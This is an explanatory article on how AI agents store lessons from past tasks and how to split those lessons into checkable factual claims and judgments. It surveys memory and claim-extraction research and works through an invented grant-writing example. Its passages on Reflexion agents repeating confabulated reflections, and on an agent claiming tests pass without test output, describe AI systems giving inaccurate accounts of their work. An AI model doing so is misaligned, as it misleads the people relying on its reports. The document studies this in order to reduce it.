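# Separating checkable factual claims from unverifiable judgments in the lessons AI agents store

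## What agents store as lessons, and how a wrong lesson lasts

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, calling tools, reading what they return and choosing the next action. The record of one attempt, including its steps, tool outputs and result, is called a trajectory. Many agents also write lessons, which are short texts about past attempts that they read before later ones. Developers rely on lessons because the model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change from one task to the next, so without a store outside the model the agent would keep nothing from earlier tasks.

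A single lesson often contains both factual claims, which an identifiable log, document, person or tool could show to be true or false, and judgments, which recommend or evaluate something and which no available source can settle. It would be useful to separate the two, check the factual claims and treat the judgments as more tentative. Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure, so the evidence comes from studies of single steps, most of them in tasks where a computer can score success.

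### From trajectory to lesson and back

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. After a task, a model reads the trajectory and writes a text about it. Software then files the text, and in better systems also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. Before a later task, the software searches the store and pastes what it finds into the model's input. In Du's notation the agent's next action is

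$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $g_t$ the agent's goals, and $R(M_t, x_t)$ whatever the search returns from the memory $M_t$. The weights $\theta$ carry no time index. Only the memory changes, and the behaviour changes with it.

*Reflexion* (2023) turned the pass/fail result or numerical score of an attempt into a written summary and gave the model that summary on the next attempt. *ExpeL* (2023) gathered experience over a set of training tasks and extracted insights to use on other tasks. Both are now dated, though researchers still run them as baselines.

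Newer systems keep a growing store of lessons. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and a body of reasoning steps or insights. Before a new task, the system finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the model's instructions. Afterwards, a language model labels the attempt a success or a failure without access to the right answer. The system extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and simply adds them to the store.

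*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system with three roles. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector draws lessons from the trajectory, and a Curator turns them into entries in a "playbook". An entry may hold a strategy, a domain concept or a common failure, and it has counters for how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. An entry that combines a fact with advice has only one pair of counters for both.

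ACE adds entries instead of rewriting the playbook because rewriting can erase stored lessons. In a trial of an earlier method, a model rewrote all the accumulated text at every step, and at one step the text shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps, fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of the agent without any lessons. But appending leaves a wrong entry in place until something removes it. The published design has a step that removes duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reran ACE on other benchmarks and reports that the public code only appends, without effective pruning.

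Lessons of this kind help agents. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, ReasoningBank raised Gemini-2.5-flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%.

### Facts and advice in one text

Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting what stored instructions contain. In *From Registry to Repository*, they studied skills, which are instruction files, usually named SKILL.md, that a coding agent loads when they are relevant to a task. They read 180 files, ten from each of 18 areas of software engineering, and sorted the content of each section by hand. They found that 76% of the files documented the use of tools and scripts and 77% recommended best practices. These shares add up to 153%, so at least 53% of the files did both.

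One skill gives the command "grepai trace callees" and explains the structure of its output, which anyone with the tool can check by running the command. Another skill advises dividing complex work into separate tasks, and no command can show whether that is good advice. But these categories only loosely match the split between factual claims and judgments. Gao and colleagues filed a skill that flags functions of more than 100 lines under "domain facts", though nobody can look up whether 100 is the right number. Because the files were sampled evenly across areas, the percentages describe the sample and not skill files in general. The files also came from a public registry and GitHub repositories, and many of them may not be based on an agent's trajectories, so they are only indirect evidence about the lessons agents store.

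The same mixture turns up easily outside software. Take an invented agent that drafts grant proposals for a charity and has stored this after a rejection:

> The foundation caps overhead at 15%. It turned down our last proposal because the budget section was too long. Open with the impact story and keep the budget to one page.

Anyone with the foundation's guidelines could confirm the cap, but the advice about the impact story has no such source. If the agent follows the lesson and its next three proposals all have one-page budgets, its records will contain no recent proposal with a longer budget to compare them with. If one of the three fails, the agent will look for the cause elsewhere or decide that one page was still too much.

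### How a wrong lesson lasts

Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain API call always fails. The agent then avoids the call, so it never collects the evidence that would correct it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two related errors. An agent may reuse a skill that succeeded once in a situation it no longer fits, or it may follow a months-old summary over fresh evidence because the search ranks the summary higher. People also remove little from skill files. When Gao and colleagues compared the first and last versions of locally written ones, additions outnumbered removals by 6.1 to 1.

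*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a longer route, which it calls error reproduction. A wrong lesson in the agent's input affects the agent's actions, and the trajectory records them. When the agent later writes a new lesson from a batch of trajectories that includes this one, the error can reappear even if the model doesn't see the old lesson at that point. Deleting the old lesson does not undo this, because the trajectories remain, and so do any lessons the agent has already written from them.

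The researchers tested several kinds of memory on three text benchmarks, ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding a product that fits a request) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). Three open-weight models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, with a test on separate tasks after each round. The researchers ran every experiment with three random seeds. After the last round, averaged over the nine pairings of model and benchmark, an agent that stored only trajectories solved 53.5% of the test tasks, one that stored only lessons solved 49.0%, and one that stored both solved 49.3%. The best average, 59.9%, came from a design that stores trajectories, writes guidance from them for the current task when that seems worthwhile, and discards the guidance afterwards.

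The paper's title overstates this a little. The nine results for ReAct, an agent with no memory between tasks, average about 41%, so storing lessons still beat storing nothing, though it did not beat storing raw records.

A second comparison isolates the effect of storing guidance. The agent wrote guidance for the current task in both conditions, which differed only in whether it kept that guidance for later tasks.

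| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 |

Storing lessons lowered success in all four cases, and far more with the weaker model, which is decent evidence that stored lessons do harm in these benchmarks. It is not yet evidence that error reproduction is the reason, since stored guidance can also hurt if it is too general or fits the old task better than the new one.

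Wang and colleagues tested whether flawed lessons tend to lead to more flawed lessons. They flagged a lesson if the agent succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it did not. They counted a lesson as the parent of a new one if it was in the agent's input during one of the trajectories the new lesson was based on. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were flagged more often than the rest, and the largest gap was 55 points. This is consistent with flawed lessons producing others, but the same pattern would appear if the agent retrieved certain lessons mostly on hard tasks. Wang and colleagues do not report group sizes, and they claim only an association.

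They also measured the immediate effect of a wrong lesson. GPT-5.5 wrote matched pairs of skills, one correct and one incorrect, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with each set. It solved 23.0% with no skills, 40.0% with the correct ones and 20.0% with the incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion. If these figures hold up, a wrong lesson does more harm by taking the place of a correct one than by making the agent worse than it would be with no lesson.

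Screening lessons before storage had mixed results. With a write gate, in which GPT-5.5 assessed each new skill before it entered memory, the lessons-only agent's success rate on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the screened skills to the design that discards its guidance, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined what the wrong lessons contained, which none of the evidence above shows. Their paper, *Honest Lying*, uses public logs of *Reflexion* agents that ran gpt-3.5-turbo, an old model, on 134 ALFWorld tasks. In 50 of these tasks, the agent wrote at least one reflection, which is a lesson about a failed attempt. The paper counts a reflection as confabulated if it doesn't mention the task's target object. For example, if the task is to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, a reflection that doesn't mention the mug counts as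 confabulated. This definition is crude, since a reflection can mention the mug and misdiagnose the failure, or omit the mug and still be true. Its advantage is that a program can apply it to old logs.

Their second measure tracks how often an agent repeats itself. For a memory $M$ of reflections $r_0, \dots, r_n$, the Reflection Repetition Rate is

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists j < i,\ \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}|}{|M| - 1}$$

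where sim compares the two texts as strings of characters. In words, it is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent has written five and three of the last four are near-copies, the rate is 0.75. From 0.5 upwards, Dixit and colleagues call the memory frozen.

By that standard, 16 of the 50 memories were frozen, and none of their 121 reflections named the right object. In the mug task, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The environment restated the correct task at the start of every attempt, so the agent could have refuted its lesson by comparing it with the task, but it never did.

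To test whether the frozen memories caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first try that had taken it seven and eight attempts with its reflections. These are the only two tasks where the lessons clearly did harm. The agent still failed to solve the other 14 in ten attempts, which the researchers attribute to the tasks being beyond the model's ability. That explanation is shaky because the paper gives an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks with memory, but elsewhere counts none of them as solved.

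The kind of feedback also seems to matter. In WebShop, where the agent learned only that it had failed, 82% of the memories were frozen, compared with 17% in HumanEval, a set of programming problems where unit tests show which check failed. The tasks differ in many other ways, so an experiment within ALFWorld is better evidence. Dixit and colleagues wrote a parser that extracts failed and repeated actions from the trajectory and adds them, with the task description, to the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory at all. A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without the parser but solved only 2 tasks.

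### Tasks without a cheap verifier

Each benchmark behind these figures has a verifier, which much real work lacks. A verifier is a procedure that scores an outcome or a claim independently of the agent's own opinion. Examples include a test suite for code and a query that checks whether a database ended up in the right state. A verifier is lightweight if running it after every attempt takes few resources.

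With a cheap verifier, a system can try to screen lessons by their results. AutoRefine, a published method that Wang and colleagues adapted as a baseline, works this way. In their version each lesson $s$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \frac{n_{\mathrm{succ}}}{n_{\mathrm{inj}} + \varepsilon} \cdot \log(1 + n_{\mathrm{inj}})$$

where $n_{\mathrm{inj}}$ counts the attempts in which the lesson was in the prompt, $n_{\mathrm{succ}}$ counts the successes among them, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every two rounds the system deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons that have had at least three uses. Even with a reliable success label for every attempt this did not do well. It beat the plain lessons-only memory in one of six settings, tied in one and lost in four, though the method also changes how lessons are written and found, so pruning alone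 may not be to blame.

The grant-writing agent cannot run the procedure quickly enough to be useful. A foundation may take months to decide and decides only once per proposal, so three uses of the lesson could take years. The decision also depends on the rival applications, the money left that year and luck. Nobody can send the same proposal to the same panel again with a two-page budget. If a proposal does win, the score rises for the whole text, including both the overhead cap and the impact story.

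A language model could grade the draft on the day it is finished, as the judge in ReasoningBank grades trajectories. But that grade is an opinion rather than verification, and a model with "keep the budget to one page" in its instructions may well give short budgets higher grades. The overhead cap is easier to check because anyone can look it up in the foundation's guidelines, whether or not the proposal wins.

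## Splitting a lesson into factual claims and judgments

Before an agent can look up the overhead cap, something has to separate the cap from the advice around it. Fact-checking researchers do something similar when they break a language model's long answer into short statements, a step called claim extraction, and then check each statement against a source. Claim extraction is the best starting point for splitting lessons because researchers have measured it fairly carefully, although most extractors discard advice.

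### Extracting claims for fact-checking

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score of a response $y$ is the share of its atomic facts $A_y$ that a chosen source $C$ supports:

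$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The formula has no category for advice or opinion. An extractor of this kind might turn the grant lesson into six items: the cap, the rejection, the length of the budget section, the reason for the rejection and the two pieces of advice. If the guidelines and the charity's files confirm only the first three, the lesson scores 50%, even if nothing in it is false.

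Min and colleagues knew about this limit. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, and they chose biographies because biographies contain little that is debatable. Pairs of annotators who checked the same facts against Wikipedia agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of them, depending on which model had written the text. These figures measure agreement on checking the facts, not on extracting them. Even so, of 30 unsupported facts sampled from one system's output, five were subjective, including a remark about an actor's "heroic" achievements that the system had copied from a journalist.

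SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) applies the FActScore extraction prompt to other subjects. It adds a step that replaces vague references with names and another that removes irrelevant claims, but it still treats whatever it extracts as checkable.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) dropped that assumption. Its method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinion. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of 360 judgments, and all three agreed on 99 of the 120 items (a Fleiss kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the raters' instructions closely matched the rule in VeriScore's prompt, so the result mostly shows that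 the model follows the rule and is weaker evidence on how many facts the method misses.

A later test suggests that it misses a lot. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators mark whether each of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. Their guidelines classed advice, opinion, speculation, interpretation and very general statements as unverifiable. The researchers then ran several extractors, including their own, Claimify, on the same answers.

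| Method | Treatment of advice | Sentences with a factual claim where it extracted something | Sentences without one where it extracted nothing | Accuracy by sentence | Claims that follow from the source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Extracts it | 99.5% | 6.5% | 65.0% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | Ignores it | 67.8% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 99.2% |
| Claimify | Removes it | 93.9% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 99.0% |

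SAFE is barely more accurate than a program that labels every sentence as containing a factual claim, which would be right for the 63% of sentences that contained one, though SAFE's prompt has no instructions for sentences without claims. VeriScore almost never extracts claims from a sentence it should leave alone, but it ignores about a third of the sentences that do contain factual claims. In a finer test of each piece of information within a sentence, Claimify handled 87.9% of the pieces correctly and VeriScore 64.7%.

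Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the test and Claimify, the method that won, and one of them labelled sentences and settled the annotators' disagreements. The finer test also leaves out the 19% of sentences where a model's labels conflicted with the human ones. Claimify's lead may therefore be smaller if others tested it. The contrast between SAFE and VeriScore is easier to trust because their prompts would lead one to expect it.

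The table mostly measures coverage, and its last column measures entailment. Metropolitansky and Larson also test whether a claim has lost context it needed. For a claim $C$, a model writes the fullest version it can, $C_{\max}$. The system then searches for evidence on each version separately and reaches a verdict on each. If the verdicts differ, $C$ lacked something important and fails. It also fails if both versions are supported but the evidence found for $C$ doesn't support $C_{\max}$. For example, an extractor might shorten a sentence about the architect of an immigration policy to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search could then confirm it with a page about a Miller who designs buildings. About 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed with Google Search, and the other extractors were only two or three points behind, so roughly one claim in five failed with each method.

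People don't find the boundary easy either. The annotators were familiar with language processing and worked on ordinary web answers, but in their first practice round they reached only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.72, or 0.86 on sentences where both annotators were confident.

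The prompt for the most recent of these methods still excludes "instructions/suggestions". Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a fairly small model to keep the checkable part of a sentence, make it self-contained, list the relations within it, such as cause or order in time, and then split it. A fact-checking model given the resulting claims reached a macro-F1 of 71.75% across six settings, compared with 69.76% for claims from VeriScore's prompt and 65.51% for claims from FActScore's. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for supported texts and another for unsupported texts, then averages the two. Three of the researchers also graded the claims without knowing which method had produced them. All three agreed in 93% of cases on whether a set of claims avoided duplicates, but in only 74% on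 whether a claim preserved the original meaning, including any causal relation, which matters a good deal for lessons.

Excluding judgments is still standard in applied work too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the summaries above Google's search results, uses an extraction prompt that excludes advisory and normative statements. If a sentence contains one specific fact among general statements, the model must extract only the fact.

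### What these tools would throw away

An extractor that follows such rules would return two claims from the grant lesson, the cap and the rejection with its supposed reason. It would return nothing from "Open with the impact story and keep the budget to one page", which is the lesson's only guidance for next time.

Discarding advice is sensible for fact-checking, since nobody needs a verdict on "try to use public transportation", but a lesson exists mainly to give advice. In text written by GPT-4, Song and colleagues' method found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books, 0.92 in replies to everyday chatbot prompts and 0.03 in stories. None of these studies ran an extractor on agents' lessons. A lesson made up of strategy tips would probably have far fewer verifiable claims per sentence than the non-fiction, and an extractor would discard most of it.

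A lesson splitter therefore has to keep everything and label it, which changes how much harm each kind of error does. If it labels a fact as a judgment, the fact stays in memory unchecked. Labeling a judgment as a fact seems worse, because the advice then goes to a checker. A web search for "open a grant proposal with an impact story" will find plenty of fundraising blogs that recommend it, and the agent may mark the advice "supported" even though nobody has tried it with this foundation. This is a reason to be as cautious as VeriScore about what counts as a fact. VeriScore's main weakness is that it misses some facts, which does less damage when those facts stay in the store.

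When Claimify can't tell which of several readings of a sentence is right, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. A lesson splitter should instead keep the sentence and flag it. It also has a better chance of resolving the ambiguity, because an agent usually writes a lesson while the trajectory is still available.

Peer reviews resemble lessons more than biographies do, because a reviewer may state a fact, an opinion and a recommendation in one sentence. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi et al., 2026) extracted 800 claims from reviews of machine-learning papers, and a model tagged 444 of them as objective and 356 as subjective. The researchers kept both groups in their main data and made a separate subset of factual claims. Extraction quality depended heavily on the model. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.915. Qwen3-4B, a small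 open model, reached 0.707, mostly because it missed claims. The researchers used Qwen3-4B anyway because of cost, and developers of agents with thousands of lessons may face the same choice.

Some designs for agent memory already store advice alongside facts. *Mem-T* (2026) gives the agent one tool for storing verifiable statements about what happened and another for actionable lessons. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents remember their work with users, sorts memories into six types, including facts about outside objects, methods for similar tasks and "stable judgment" rules. Sorting entries is useful, but it doesn't separate the facts and judgments within a single entry. None of the six types covers the relation between a fact and the advice drawn from it.

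### A procedure for splitting a lesson

The procedure below combines parts of these methods with some steps they lack. It is an untested synthesis and not a published algorithm.

The first step is to rewrite the lesson so that each sentence makes sense on its own. In the grant lesson, this means replacing "the foundation" with its name and "our last proposal" with a title and date, such as March 2026, and adding the edition of the guidelines. The prompt in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) similarly builds each stored fact from a subject, a relation, a concrete value and any qualifier it needs, with a time where that distinguishes repeated events. For software lessons, the qualifier will often be a version number.

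These details can change the verdict. Suppose the foundation capped overhead at 10% until last year. A checker that searches for "the foundation caps overhead at 15%" may find the old guidelines and mark a true claim as contradicted. If the claim included the year, the checker would look for the right document. But the model might guess the year. Claimify puts details inferred from context in square brackets, and a lesson splitter could do the same, so that whoever checks the claim knows which words weren't in the original.

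The next step is to list the lesson's claims. It asserts that the foundation caps overhead at 15% and turned down the March proposal, and it implies that the budget section was longer than one page. "Too long" combines that length with an evaluation of it. The submitted file shows the length, but whether it was too long is a judgment unless the guidelines set a page limit.

The splitter should then list the factual claims that each instruction implies. "Keep the budget to one page" implies that the guidelines allow a one-page budget. If the foundation requires its own four-page budget form, following the advice could disqualify the next proposal. An extractor that drops instructions also drops this claim, although it is one of the most useful to check and takes about a minute. The splitter should record it as an open question. *DyadMem* has a good rule that a premise implied by a question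 is never a confirmed fact, so a user who asks "is my shoe broken?" has not reported a broken shoe. The same rule should apply to instructions, because an agent can recommend a one-page budget without showing that the foundation accepts one.

A claim can be split indefinitely. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim that California banned plastic bags can be broken down until one part is "California exists". When Magomere and colleagues ran FActScore's prompt, it produced items such as "1942 is a year" and an average of 22.9 claims per text, compared with 8.1 for their own method. Each extra claim requires another search and another check. For lessons, it is reasonable to stop splitting when a single source could be enough to check the whole item.

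The next step is to record, for each item, which source or tool would settle it and roughly how much effort the check would take. The fact-checking methods don't need this step because their developers fix the source in advance, such as Wikipedia, a web search or the paper under review, but an agent may have a dozen possible sources, including its own trajectory. Naming the source also helps prevent items from being labelled checkable without good reason, because "somebody could check this" can be said of almost anything, while a specific source such as "page 3 of the guidelines" can be confirmed to exist.

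A claim that connects two others should be a separate item in a lesson, because the rejection and the long budget can both be real even if one did not cause the other. In a biographical example from Song and colleagues, a checker could confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he had a reputation as a great martial artist, and still not know whether the win "solidified" the reputation. Magomere and colleagues also identify causal relations before splitting, but they then write the relation back into one of the claims.

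If the rejection letter mentions the budget's length, then "the letter gave length as a reason" is a factual claim that can be checked against the letter. The letter doesn't show whether length actually decided the vote, though the two claims are easy to confuse. The same distinction applies to attributions in the prompt by Magomere and colleagues, where "X predicts Y" counts as checkable even when Y is speculation.

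The last step is to compare the parts with the original. A reader should be able to reconstruct the lesson from the parts alone, and the parts should add nothing except the presuppositions and the bracketed details. This comparison catches both omissions and misreadings. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, one sentence described Harrison Ford's parents as a former radio actress and an advertising executive. With VeriScore's prompt, the extractor produced the claim that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy, and the checker then rejected the original sentence, which was true.

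A second model or a person should make this comparison, since the model that made the error may well repeat it. Even then, the comparison won't be very reliable. It requires judging whether the parts preserve the original meaning and cover all of it. When the three researchers graded claims on those two questions, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.5, the lowest among the five criteria they used.

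Applied to the grant lesson, the procedure gives this division:

| Item | Kind | What would settle it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's current guidelines cap overhead at 15% | Factual claim | The guidelines | A minute |
| The foundation turned down the March 2026 proposal | Factual claim | The decision letter | A minute |
| The proposal's budget section was longer than one page | Factual claim | The submitted file | Seconds |
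| The foundation turned it down because of that length | Connecting claim | The panel's notes, or a staff member willing to explain | An email, perhaps with no reply |
| The guidelines allow a one-page budget | Factual claim, presupposed | The guidelines | A minute |
| Open with the impact story | Judgment | Nothing available | |
| Keep the budget to one page | Judgment | Nothing available | |

The lesson had three sentences and now has seven items, four of which the agent can check in a few minutes. The two judgments keep their original wording.

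### Statements near the boundary

The grant lesson is fairly easy to split, but many lessons contain statements that look like facts and work as advice, or the other way round.

The lesson "the v2 interface is more reliable" is closer to praise than to a claim. It resembles "Tesla is very successful", which Magomere and colleagues use in their annotation guidelines as an example of something nobody can verify. Their matching example of a verifiable claim gives Tesla's revenue for a particular quarter. If the agent has logs for both interfaces, it can make the lesson checkable in the same way by writing "in September, v2 returned errors on a smaller share of calls than v1", and a short script can count the errors. The judgment that v2 is the better one to use also depends on things like speed and how serious the errors are. If the agent only ever called v2, its logs cannot support any comparison.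 The lesson "v2 is deprecated", a status that *Mem-T* gives as an example of a fact, needs no rewording because the provider's documentation settles it.

"Users prefer short replies" has a similar problem with scope. *Mem-T* also counts "the user prefers Python for backend tasks" as a fact, which is reasonable if the user said so in a recorded conversation. Checking a claim about users in general requires ratings or a survey, and a definition of "short". An agent that wrote this lesson after two complaints knows only that two users complained about long replies. The general statement is still a factual claim if the company collects ratings that could test it. If nobody collects them, the statement is a guess, and the splitter should not treat the two complaints as survey evidence.

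"Always confirm before refunding" is an instruction, so the extractors would drop it. Whether it contains a factual claim or is a judgment depends on where it came from. If it came from a company's refund policy, it contains the claim "the policy requires confirmation", which can be checked against the policy document. The agent should then follow the rule whether or not it improves results. *DyadMem* has a separate type for things the user explicitly told the agent always or never to do. If the agent made up the rule after one mistaken refund, the same instruction is a judgment, and someone might reasonably decide that confirming every two-dollar refund wastes customers' time. The splitter can't tell which case applies from the wording alone, so it needs the trajectory or the record of who gave the instruction. The rule may also presuppose that refunds are hard to reverse, which can probably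 be checked in the payment provider's documentation.

### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

Most judgments can be verified by someone at some point. People call a statement unverifiable in three different situations, and a splitter should record which one applies.

Some statements cannot be settled even in principle, because people could agree on every fact and still disagree about them. One example is "A charity this small shouldn't spend a week on a grant this size," which depends on what the charity's staff think their time is for. The Claimify annotators used roughly this meaning of "unverifiable." Their instructions were to ignore whether evidence exists and consider only whether a statement could be objectively verified.

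Other statements are true or false, but the agent currently has no source it can check them against. The panel members may know why they turned down the proposal, while the charity has only a form letter. Such statements are common even among claims that an extractor has selected as verifiable. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 of these claims against search results, and the annotators could not reach a verdict on 42%. Usually the results did not mention some part of the claim, or did not confirm the connection between its parts.

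The remaining statements are impractical to check. A large enough experiment would show whether opening with the impact story helps, but no charity sends out enough comparable proposals to run one, so the advice counts as a judgment. Much of the advice in lessons is probably of this kind. It predicts what will work, and it looks like a matter of taste only because it is so hard to test.

Whether a statement counts as a factual claim or a judgment therefore depends on the agent's sources. In the peer-review data, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had the same 800 claims labelled twice, each time by two models with a human to settle disagreements. The labellers left 359 claims undetermined when they had only the manuscript, and 84 when they had only the discussion between authors and reviewers.

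A source that answers more questions is not always better. Authors have a stake in how a dispute about their paper turns out. The discussion also left more claims only partially supported (310, compared with 93 for the manuscript). Claims in factual form can be hard to settle too. The two models disagreed and needed a human slightly more often on claims tagged objective (41.4%) than on those tagged subjective (38.2%).

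Access to the charity's mailbox might let the grant-writing agent check a claim it couldn't check before. If a programme officer once explained the rejection in an email, the agent can at least check what the foundation says its reason was. Claims can also become uncheckable, for instance when a service deletes its old logs or the colleague who attended the meeting leaves. It helps to store the date and the available sources with each label. When the agent gains a new tool, it can then return to the items that lacked a source or took too much work to check, and skip those that depend on what the charity values.

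## Checking the factual claims against logs, documents and tools

The grant lesson includes the claim that the foundation caps overhead at 15%. The agent could check whether anything in its own history showed a 15% cap, or whether the foundation actually has one. The answers can differ, so the agent needs to know which question it is asking before it looks up a factual claim like this.

Suppose the agent read the figure in March on an advice website's two-year-old page. The trajectory contains the page, so it supports the claim. But the foundation's current guidelines set the cap at 12%, so the claim is false. A model can also fill in a figure that appears nowhere in the trajectory and get it right by luck.

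Both checks are worth running because they detect different faults. If a claim has no basis in the trajectory, the model probably misread something or made the claim up while writing the lesson. If the claim matches the trajectory but is false, the source was bad, and the agent should recheck any other lessons from the same website.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers record what agents do, similarly distinguishes what influenced an agent from what supports a claim. A false memory can cause an action without supporting any claim. So a trajectory in which the agent budgets for 15% overhead is good evidence of what the agent believed, but no evidence about the foundation.

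### What the verdicts mean

A check ends in one of three verdicts. A claim is supported if it is in the source or follows directly from what is there. It is contradicted if it and a statement in the source cannot both be true. In every other case the claim is unresolved, including when the source contains nothing about the subject.

*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedic text written by a language model, includes this rule in its checking prompt. If a claim gives a founding date of 1850, evidence that gives 1920 refutes it, but evidence with no founding date is insufficient. Without the rule, a model tends to treat missing evidence as refutation, which inflates the count of false claims. An agent that made this mistake with its lessons would discard true claims whenever its search missed the right page.

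There is one exception. A missing record does count against a claim if the source is complete for the thing in question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of someone who wants to know whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the top 20 search results, the answer is still unknown. It is also unknown if the phrase is missing from the full index of the main track, since the paper could have been in another track. Only the full index of the whole conference justifies a "no". If $S(q)$ is the scope of the question and $S(E)$ the scope that the evidence $E$ covers, a negative answer requires that $E$ be complete for $S(E)$ and that

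$$S(q) \subseteq S(E)$$

An unabridged log of a run records every tool call the agent made. If a lesson claims that the agent called the payment tool twice and the log contains one call, the log contradicts the lesson. But the log can't show that nobody at the charity phoned the foundation.

Language models are unreliable at judging whether a source is complete. Min, Edemacu and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of test items, each with the same question and listed facts but different source coverage. Models from three families often recognised a complete source even when the text only implied that it was complete, but also tended to treat partial sources as complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unjustified "unknown" answers, or the reverse. It therefore seems safer for the agent's software to label each source with its coverage, such as "full log of one run"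 or "first ten search results", than to let the model infer it.

Sources can also disagree. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a fourth verdict, conflicting evidence, for claims with evidence on both sides and nothing to decide between them. An agent with only three verdicts should mark such a claim unresolved and keep both passages. If the passages come from two editions of the guidelines, the dates will probably resolve the conflict.

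"Unresolved" may be the hardest verdict to get right. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in the second AVeriTeC task, a competition between fact-checking systems, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. It also treats finding the evidence and having enough of it as separate questions. An agent should record which of the two failed, so that it knows whether to search again for a document it missed or look for a different source because the document it found doesn't settle the claim.

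### Four places to look

To check a claim about what happened in a task, the checker searches the raw trajectory for the tool call, output or message that shows the event. Finding it supports the claim for that run only. The check fails if the software has cut the log short or if the checker opens the log of a different attempt. It can also fail if the checker mistakes the agent's commentary for a result, for example by accepting "All tests pass now" when the log contains no test output.

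A check can also fail because it searches too little of the history. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), searching more of the history recovered support for nearly 60% of the memories whose own citations were insufficient. Searching a summary of the history is even worse, because a summary drops details. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 378 questions about long conversations that their system got wrong when it had only summaries. In 41% of these cases, the summaries it retrieved didn't contain the information, and in 29% they had replaced something specific with something general, such as "Sweden" with "her home country".

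To check a claim about a rule, the checker takes the claim, with its date, and fetches the current official text, in this case the foundation's guidelines rather than a web page about them. The guidelines then support or contradict the 15% figure. The check fails if the page is outdated or the source is wrong, such as the guidelines for another of the foundation's grant programmes. It can also fail if several websites have copied the same wrong figure, because the checker may count each copy as a separate confirmation. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a design for controlling what agents store and assert, merges near-identical passages before it counts independent sources, and it requires more proof for riskier uses of a claim. But counting sources only matters when there is no authoritative document, and for the overhead cap, one current copy of the guidelines is enough.

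To check a claim about a tool, an agent can read the tool's schema, the formal description of the inputs it accepts, to see how the tool should behave, or call the tool to see what it returns. A call only shows what happened with one input at one moment, so if the service was down, the call will seem to confirm a claim that the tool never works. Some calls are also unsafe to try, and an agent should not issue a refund just to find out whether refunds are reversible.

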